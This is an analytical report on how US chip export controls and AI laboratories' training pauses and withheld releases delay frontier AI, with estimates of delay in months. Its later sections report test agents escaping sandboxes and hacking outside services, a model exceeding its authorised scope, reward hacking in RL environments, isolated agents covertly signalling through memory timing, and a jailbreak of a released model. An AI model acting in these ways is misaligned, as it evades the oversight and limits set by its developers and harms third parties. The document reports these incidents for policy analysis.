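People who say the controls backfired usually start with DeepSeek. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models from earlier that year. According to DeepSeek, the final training run took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours and cost an estimated $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 does, and many of DeepSeek's new techniques suit chips with that weakness. The law professor Angela Zhang called such gains in efficiency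 "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions".

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) uses Tencent, the Chinese video game and internet company, to argue that hardware controls are futile. It finds that Tencent became more efficient on chips the controls allowed, but it also finds evidence in Tencent's published code that the company had used restricted chips. If Tencent could still get restricted chips, its efficiency gains are weaker evidence that a shortage forced it to innovate. The paper also has no comparison group, so it can't show how efficient Tencent would have become with unlimited chips.

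On chipmaking, CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have mainly sped up China's adoption of its own equipment and products. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, urged policymakers to ask whether the strategy was working before tightening it further.

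Gregory Allen responded to the argument about efficiency in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, written soon after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. He accepts that the H800's limits influenced which techniques DeepSeek worked on, but points out that every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already trying to get more from its chips, so DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had worked intensively on computing efficiency before the controls existed because high-frequency trading depends on speed.

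Allen's second objection is that the argument leaves out the counterfactual: "how much further along might China be in the absence of export controls?" Before the controls, he says, leading Chinese companies were filing more AI patents than their American counterparts and spending nearly as much on data centres, so without the controls China might be ahead by now. He adds that the chips withheld from China went mostly to American customers.

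The shortfall formula makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose the shortage leads a developer to improve its algorithms by an extra factor e, beyond what it would have achieved anyway. With r as the shortfall in chips and G as the yearly growth of effective compute, the delay in years becomes

D = ln(r/e) / ln G

The control speeds the developer up only if e is larger than r. With half the chips and G = 15, the control delays the developer by 3.1 months if the shortage prompts no extra efficiency improvement, and by 1.9 months if it prompts an extra 30 percent. To gain time, the developer would need to more than double its efficiency on top of normal progress. At an extra factor of 2.5, it would gain one month.

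Allen's first objection implies that e is close to one. His evidence supports this but doesn't prove it, because a company that already wants efficiency may pursue it harder when chips are scarce. But DeepSeek is a poor test because the shortage it faced before V3 was fairly mild. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, and Allen reports that the A800 and H800 were close enough to the originals that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle. Some of DeepSeek's techniques also made up for the H800's slower connections, so they partly restored performance that the export controls had taken away.

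Allen conjectures that China might have been ahead, but he doesn't estimate how likely that was. The 2007 study does answer his question for one outcome, because its comparison group represents what would have happened without the rule. On that evidence, a control can increase research in the country it targets. The backfire argument holds only if the extra research outweighed the lost imports, and we can't determine that from the study.

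The controls can increase Huawei's chip sales and still reduce China's total computing power, as long as Huawei's extra chips provide less than the lost imports would have. Huawei's small output relative to Nvidia's suggests that this was still the case in 2026. The controls could more plausibly backfire over a longer period. In the 2007 study, the rise in patenting lasted at least six years. A Chinese chip industry that grew up behind the controls could eventually supply more than Nvidia would have sold. Allen himself says that controls can at best slow China's progress towards its own chips.

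DeepSeek published its efficiency methods in detail, and American companies, which have far more chips, began to adopt them. If the controls did lead to some of these methods, they helped American companies as well as DeepSeek, and might have sped up progress at the global frontier even while delaying Chinese laboratories.

### Why nobody has compared AI laboratories this way

Patents and profits are only indirect measures of how capable a company's models are. A patent count would miss DeepSeek's main techniques, which it published in research papers, and a laboratory can lose money for years while its models improve. To estimate any delay from export controls, researchers would have to measure the models' capabilities directly, for example by comparing when each laboratory reached a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

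Researchers would need to compare Chinese laboratories with similar ones that the controls did not affect. No leading Chinese laboratory qualifies, because the chip rules apply to every company headquartered in China. American laboratories are a poor substitute because they may have gained from the controls and because Chinese laboratories learn from American models. Developers in other countries don't have the same home market, government support or supply of engineers as Chinese laboratories.

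Even with a perfect comparison group, a study might include too few firms to rule out chance. Suppose two of six leading Chinese laboratories had kept full access to Nvidia's chips, and both then built better models than the other four. There are 15 ways to choose two laboratories out of six, so those two would come out on top by chance about 7 percent of the time. Even the clearest possible result would therefore miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

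## What Chinese laboratories report about shortages

Because there is no comparison group, the most direct evidence on AI laboratories comes from the people who run them. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. He didn't estimate how much sooner his models would have appeared with more chips. In 2025 Chinese developers reported shortages that mainly affected their ability to serve users. By late 2026 they also expected to train new models more slowly, because the United States had restricted the computing power they rented abroad.

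### Slow services in 2025

A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot acknowledged users' complaints that the model was extremely slow. DeepSeek postponed its newest model to avoid similar trouble, according to The Information, as cited by Mint. DeepSeek had restricted outside programmers' access to R1 earlier that year.

Serving models works best on chips that balance speed, energy use and the ability to move data. Chinese companies favoured the H20 for this until the licence requirement of April 2025. Mint concluded that serving was the bottleneck, because the best-funded Chinese laboratories could still start training runs about as large as those of their Western competitors.

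Mint also suggests that the shortage helps explain why Chinese companies let anyone download their models. If Moonshot can't serve all its users, an American hosting company with plenty of Nvidia chips can run Kimi K2 for them. Moonshot lost customers, but users outside China may have lost little. Alibaba had less trouble because it owns a large cloud business and its new Qwen3 model was only a quarter the size of Kimi K2.

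Tencent reported a similar problem in 2025, saying that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business because it was keeping AI chips for its own use, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. A year later it was renting out graphics processors, and its cloud revenue was growing by 35 percent a year. Tencent's shortage of chips for customers seems to have eased before the new American rule.

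### The American rule of November 2026

Under the rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, chip suppliers need a licence once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is roughly 750 chips:

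12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター リモートアクセスを阻止するアメリカの規制強化が直撃* quotes an analyst at S&P Global Ratings who put this at about one megawatt of electrical capacity, which most data centres exceed. He also said that operators had leased many of South-East Asia's large data centres to Chinese companies.

A company with 750 H100s can still train a model, but not a current flagship. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about five months on those chips, which calculate as fast as the H800s DeepSeek used. If training runs have since grown fourfold or fivefold a year, a flagship run two years after V3 would take seven to ten years on the same 750 chips.

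According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them, so splitting work between such sites doesn't avoid the licence requirement. The requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule has a narrow exception for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, if they don't use generative AI.

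The affected customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exception covers only preapproved companies.

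Operators of existing rentals have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rentals did not have to stop at once. VOA reports that BIS, in guidance on 1 December, gave the deadline for some operators as 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions" under the rule, which Morrison Foerster quotes, so the main threat is to their supply of new chips. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports BIS's view that earlier rules already restricted some rentals, so the operators of those rentals may have reason to stop sooner. How much computing power Chinese developers lose therefore depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many operators leave the business before the deadline.

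### What Tencent and Alibaba expect

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule would affect the training of the company's Hunyuan models and that the next version would take longer, but he did not say how much longer. Tencent had released a major version about every two months in 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, so even doubling that interval would delay the next one by only about two months. 卫夕指北 (2026) reports in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent had also withdrawn from some prepaid contracts for computing power.

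Tencent expected little harm to its services. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that cloud revenue came mainly from WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant for office work, and from selling access to models. Both can run on Chinese chips, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Chinese companies had nearly the opposite problem in 2025, when they could train large models but struggled to serve them. The founder of an education company said in an AFP report published by The Straits Times that the restrictions had hardly affected firms that build applications, because few train their own models and those that do can manage without the best chips.

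Lau also predicted that the domestic supply chain would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, Hindustan Times reported. He has also said that Alibaba is training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it designs itself. Neither executive said how many months shortages would delay his company.

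### The schedules at Z.ai and Moonshot

Smaller laboratories are less protected from shortages than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are thought to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and which get priority for the best Chinese ones. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax don't make a profit, and Hindustan Times points out that they have to keep releasing models to raise money.

The most specific reports of delay come from a Reuters article of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Two unnamed people said that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and had not done so. One of them said that Z.ai had then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but that the American rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A first-quarter release would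 be two to four months later than Z.ai originally planned.

Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expected this six-month interval to stretch to 12 months or longer if it lost all access to computing power abroad. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 might not arrive until about mid-2027, roughly six months later than at the earlier pace. If the interval stayed at 12 months, the flagship model after K4 would be a year behind that pace.

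| Reported effect | Status in early December 2026 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 slow for users, July 2025 | Happened | Moonshot |
| DeepSeek's release postponed, mid-2025 | Said to have happened | The Information |
| Tencent's cloud growth held back, 2025 | Happened | Tencent |
| GLM-5.5 misses November 2026 | Said to have happened | Two unnamed people |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | Forecast | One unnamed person |
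| Kimi releases 12 months or more apart | Forecast if all overseas access ends | One unnamed person |
| Next Hunyuan model takes longer | Forecast, no length given | Tencent |
| Alibaba's shortage gets worse | Forecast for the next two years | Alibaba |

The Moonshot forecast is plausible if the company depends heavily on rented chips. By the shortfall formula, a developer would have to lose about 55 percent of its computing power to be delayed six months if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and 74 percent if it grows 15-fold. Chinese developers as a group rent only about a third of the computing power they can use for frontier training, so a six-month delay at Moonshot wouldn't imply the same delay across the industry.

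Moonshot may not lose all its overseas access either. BIS may license some of its providers, and Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe, although the same licence requirement applies there. A consultant quoted in Hindustan Times thought that middlemen might lease chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. However, The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

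American policy may also have delayed GLM-5.5 by less time than Z.ai missed its target. The model has roughly three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built its previous release, and companies often underestimate how long such a large step will take. To calculate the delay, one would need to know when Z.ai would have finished with unrestricted chips, which may be later than it planned.

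### Distillation as a competing explanation

In the same months, American companies made it harder to distil their models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which serve as worked examples when they show its reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture.

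One person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late, and expected the chip rule to delay it further. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed that company too, and that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, one company's safeguards delayed Moonshot less than they would have if every American company had adopted them.

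Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power. Post-training then improves how it performs particular tasks, often with the kind of data that distillation provides. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told VOA that defences against distillation would probably take effect first, in the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on rented computing power would mainly delay the pretraining of flagship models.

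The rule probably didn't cause GLM-5.5 to miss its November date, because it took effect with only 11 days left in the month and many existing rentals could continue until February. But Chan's distinction doesn't fit Z.ai perfectly. On 23 November, while the flagship was late, the company released GLM-5.4, an intermediate model of the kind he expected the defences to slow. The flagship may have needed more distilled data for its own post-training, or Z.ai may have had trouble training such a large model.

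The two causes can also make each other worse. A laboratory that can't copy worked answers has to generate its own, usually by having a model attempt the same problems many times, and that takes chips. Suppose the defences alone would delay a model by two months, the loss of rented chips alone by three, and both together by seven. Removing the defences would then save four months and removing the rule would save five, so an analyst who attributed those amounts to the two causes would count two of the seven months twice.

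### What the witnesses stand to gain

Tencent's warning about Hunyuan is fairly believable because a listed company seldom benefits from telling investors that its next product will be late. But the warning also gives Tencent an excuse in advance, especially since the company stressed that the rule would affect the whole Chinese market. Its statement that cloud revenue was safe deserves more suspicion because investors wanted to hear it. The cancelled contracts are better evidence than either statement, since Tencent had already paid for the computing power.

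Wu's warning about a growing shortage supports Alibaba's case for spending on its own chips. Smaller laboratories have a stronger reason to sound confident, because they need investors. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Reports that Z.ai and Moonshot are behind schedule are somewhat more credible because they conflict with the laboratories' interest in sounding confident. But Reuters does not identify its sources or their reasons for talking. A source who wanted Washington to relax the rule, or Beijing to admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, would have reason to give a gloomy forecast.

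The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have interests here too, because they compete with the laboratories they accuse, and evidence of large-scale distillation strengthens the case for restricting those laboratories. Public opinion in China may also look more optimistic than it is. The Shanghai investor Bob Chen, who called the chip rule and the defences together a short-term "total lockdown", wrote a widely shared post titled "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", which was later taken down, according to The Straits Times.

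### What could separate the two causes in 2027

If one cause is much more important than the other, developments in 2027 should look different.

| What to observe | If lost chips matter most | If distillation defences matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing models | Arrive roughly on schedule | Arrive late or improve little |
| New flagships | Latest at companies that rented abroad | Latest at companies that relied on distillation |
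| BIS licenses a laboratory's data centre | Its schedule recovers | Little changes |
| A laboratory finds another strong model to distil | Little changes | Its progress recovers |

Delays at Moonshot and Alibaba would be the hardest to attribute to one cause. Both depend more than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and Anthropic has accused both of distillation. Z.ai is a better test because it faces the same accusation but has been adapting its systems to Huawei's chips. If Z.ai's models fall as far behind as Moonshot's, defences against distillation are probably an important cause. If Moonshot's fall much further behind, losing access to overseas chips probably matters more.

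Licensing decisions could provide an even better comparison. If BIS approves one laboratory's data centre and refuses another's, researchers can compare the two laboratories before and after the decisions, while American defences against distillation stay the same for both. They would have to check why BIS treated the laboratories differently, because it might have approved the one training the less ambitious model.

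The move to Chinese chips will complicate all these comparisons, because a laboratory that switches may lose months to unreliable hardware and unfamiliar software. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei chips, so if that model is late, the cause could be the difficulty of switching more than the number of chips DeepSeek has. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei-based systems can sustain long training runs at nearly the performance of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, and laboratories that have already adapted to domestic hardware to have a head start.

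Kimi K4's release date will be informative about the licence rule's effect only if it is late. If K4 appears in January, as Moonshot's usual schedule implies, the company will have trained it largely before the licence deadline. The flagship after K4 will be the first that Moonshot trains mostly after February 2027.

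## Pauses and withheld releases by American laboratories

American laboratories have far more chips than Moonshot or Z.ai, but several times since 2019 they have withheld a finished model from the public or paused part of their training. They usually announce what they have stopped, and sometimes for how long, but they seldom publish their original schedule, so outsiders know the length of a pause much better than the delay it caused. Most of the withheld models reached the public between two weeks and a year late. The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and there is no good evidence that any of them changed when a capability first appeared anywhere.

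### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text from its opening lines. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company said it would not yet publish the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It published a version less than a tenth of that size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

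Other developers caught up in the meantime. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia announced the same month that it had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full GPT-2, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone who wanted a model of that kind therefore waited six months rather than nine. OpenAI had the full model throughout and described GPT-3, more than a hundred times as large, in May 2020. Nothing suggests that GPT-3 would have come sooner if GPT-2 had been public from the start.

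Anthropic's first withheld model is a more interesting case, because releasing it might have changed what everyone else did. According to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, ten to twelve months after training it, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

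If a public release of Claude had set off the boom that ChatGPT later did, new money and new competitors would have entered the field perhaps half a year sooner. Based on Christiano's and his critic's estimates for ChatGPT, withholding Claude might have delayed AGI by one to sixteen weeks. This assumes that the public would have adopted a chatbot from a company barely a year old, and that Anthropic had enough chips to serve it. If either assumption is wrong, the decision delayed only the public's access to Claude.

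### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

In early April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of the danger to cybersecurity, as Gizmodo reported. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead. By 12 June the public could use Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes Fable as a version with the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more guardrails. So the public waited about two months longer than the selected organisations, and less than four months longer than Anthropic's own staff, who had been using a version since 24 February.

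Those two months mattered to some people outside the company. A security researcher who works on open-source software told Axios that he uses frontier models to track the development of AI skills such as finding software flaws, and he worried that restrictions would make it harder for defenders to see what was coming. Anthropic's competitors lost much less, and by late June OpenAI had made its hacking model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive. Axios reported that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

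Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose public release was planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same time, so only customers who needed capabilities unique to Astra lost time. Astra already existed, so the decision could not delay the date on which its capabilities first appeared.

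The same reasoning applies to any finished model. Suppose a company finishes one model in January, releases it in April and finishes the next in July. Its users lose three months with the first model. But its researchers have been working with that model since January, and if they would have finished the next one in July anyway, the company has lost no time. If it then releases the July model immediately, its users catch up too.

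Withholding can still slow a developer indirectly. The company earns less money to spend on chips and learns less from users' complaints, and it may move staff from building models to securing them. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic moved many employees, including around 150 product engineers, to security work from early April. This work took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, add that researchers who normally work on pretraining took on security tasks, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's progress slowed in the spring of 2026. But the researchers' time went to security work, much of which Anthropic would have needed even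 if it had released Mythos to everyone.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

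The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as outside it, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers, Americans included, rather than try to sort them by nationality. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In the last full week of June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

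*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The government can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. In late June, OpenAI was also limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and it released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public about two weeks later.

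Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew a great deal of attention during the suspension. Axios reported that it "rocked the internet" by matching models like Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans who were "cutting each other off left and right". The order made GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier by removing the two strongest models from the comparison for 18 days, but it did not improve GLM-5.2, which Z.ai must have trained before 12 June. CAISI later found the model about six months behind American models overall.

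There is no evidence that the order set back the frontier of AI. Both models existed before it took effect, and Bove concludes that their return restored the situation of two weeks earlier. The order could have delayed later models, because foreign employees lost a tool they may have used for research. But even if all work on Anthropic's next model had stopped, the delay would have been 18 days, and neither Anthropic nor the government has reported any such delay. The agreement that ended the order may affect users for longer. In it, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. An executive order signed in June also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to such models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. If testing takes the full 30 days and the company doesn't start it early, every new model will reach its first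 customers a month later than it otherwise would.

### The open letter of 2023

The best-known call for a training pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini models, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

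The letter therefore caused no delay that anyone has identified. More generally, the effect of an announced pause depends on how much training a company had planned for that period, which can't be judged from the pause's length. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI could have promised a six-month pause and given up very little, while the same promise would have interrupted work already under way at Google.

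### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

In mid-July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed these runs one at a time and let them resume under tighter controls. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release.

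The two weeks were over by the time OpenAI announced them. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Much of the work on Astra, its next model, was also on hold, for a separate reason. On 7 August OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached the level its safety policy calls "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI gave no timetable for resuming that work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

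OpenAI restarted a large RL run on 28 August, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced hacking capabilities. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it originally meant to release Astra, so the total delay is unknown, but the slowdown announced on 7 August is unlikely to account for more than four weeks of it.

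The Straits Times assumes that the run on hold was the one that would produce Astra. OpenAI didn't identify it that way in its post, and this is unlikely because the company would have had six days to complete its largest RL run and release the result. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run up to then, on more than 100,000 processors. Most of that training must have taken place before August. The postponed run was more likely meant for a later model, so any delay would affect a release after Astra. OpenAI lost about six weeks if it had planned to start the run immediately after the July attack, but almost no time if it had planned to start at the end of August.

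OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were. It had just had a serious accident, so it had reason to stress how much it was giving up, though its dependence on investors also gave it reason not to exaggerate. More usefully, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

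The shortfall formula gives an upper limit on the delay from monitoring. If all of OpenAI's computing power went into monitored inference, the company would need 1.2 times as much to do the same work. That would delay it by about six weeks if effective compute grows fivefold a year, or under four weeks if it grows 15-fold. The actual delay is shorter because OpenAI also uses its chips for other things, such as pretraining. But OpenAI needs the extra computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, so monitoring could end up delaying its models more than the two-week pause did.

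### Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training

Anthropic had a similar accident. It disclosed in July that models under test had broken into the systems of three organisations, after errors in an outside company's test environment gave the models access to the internet. At the time it argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. But on 31 August it revealed that it had paused hacking tests by outside organisations, briefly paused its own tests of unreleased models, and paused reinforcement learning (RL) in higher-risk environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, such as finding a flaw in a computer system.

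Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compares the two companies' measures, but Anthropic's pause was narrower because training in lower-risk environments continued. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it used the time to build a classifier that detects when a model misbehaves in the environments it had paused. Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, adds that the company rebuilt its training system after finding problems with more than 10 percent of its exercises, including some in which a model could earn its reward without completing the task.

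Anthropic had resumed its own hacking tests and most reinforcement learning by 31 August. Dey reported that the outside tests had also restarted, but Gizmodo read the same announcement as leaving open whether they had. Some high-risk environments remained on hold until staff could review them by hand or install an updated classifier. Anthropic planned to do this soon but gave no completion date.

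No release is known to have slipped because of the pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September, but this is weak evidence of how much the pause slowed the company. According to *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a LessWrong post, Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before and spent the last few weeks in pre-release checks. If so, the lost weeks of RL would affect a later model. The post also argues that stopping higher-risk RL probably set Anthropic back much more than stopping the hacking tests, since tests only measure a model while RL improves it.

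OpenAI and Anthropic paused during the same weeks, apparently without an agreement to do so. The overlap could have made their pauses more effective than a pause by only one of them. Frontier AI could still have advanced on schedule if another developer, such as Google, was equally close to the next advance, or if that advance depended on work neither company had interrupted.

### The 11-day pause in September

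On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This pause was broader than the one in August. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed both RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Its staff had therefore lost at least some use of the models as well as the chance to improve them, which doesn't happen when a company only withholds a release.

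During the pause, OpenAI continued its security work by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their isolated environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems. In one experiment, agents that were supposed to have no contact passed information to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training, but did not announce the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

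Training resumed under a new restriction that may matter more than the 11-day pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without any connection to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages to teach them to browse. This could make the models slower to learn tasks that depend on live websites, though OpenAI has not said whether it does.

The pause itself delayed the frontier by at most 11 days, and may not have delayed it at all. Four weeks after OpenAI resumed training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index. If Anthropic was also ahead in unreleased models, the pause delayed a company that was already behind the frontier. OpenAI may also have recovered some of the lost time by running more training in October than it had planned.

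### How much time a joint slowdown would buy

Both companies say they would prefer to slow down together. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. More than 1,000 technology company employees signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Mills and Sabin report that the leading companies also signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping.

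Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Verification matters because a company that secretly kept training would gain on the others.

Few of these advocates say how much time they expect to gain. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing has no fixed length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that laboratories should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. By that definition, a slowdown might last two weeks for one model and a year for the next, so nobody could state the delay in advance.

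Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a figure of "an extra year or two" for a slowdown. His reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) connects such a slowdown to export controls. He argued that if democracies deny chips and chipmaking tools to autocracies, they gain a lead of a few years and can use part of it to develop AI more carefully without falling behind. Companies within the democracies would still compete with each other, so he wanted industry standards and regulation to hold them all to the same pace.

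Most measurements put the American lead at four to eight months. If Chinese developers kept to their old schedule, an American slowdown could delay the frontier by no more than that. Stamos told Axios that China may well have much better models in private, in which case the delay would be shorter.

Amodei's figure becomes more plausible if a slowdown in America also slows China. With a six-month lead, America could delay for a year without falling behind only if Chinese developers lost at least half a month for every month of the delay. For a two-year delay, they would have to lose three-quarters of a month. Reports that defences against distillation slowed Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that Chinese developers would lose some time, but nobody has measured how much. Tighter export controls could also lengthen the lead. Even with a one-year lead, though, America could delay for more than a year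 only if Chinese developers slowed down too, either because they rely on copying American models or because China agreed to it.

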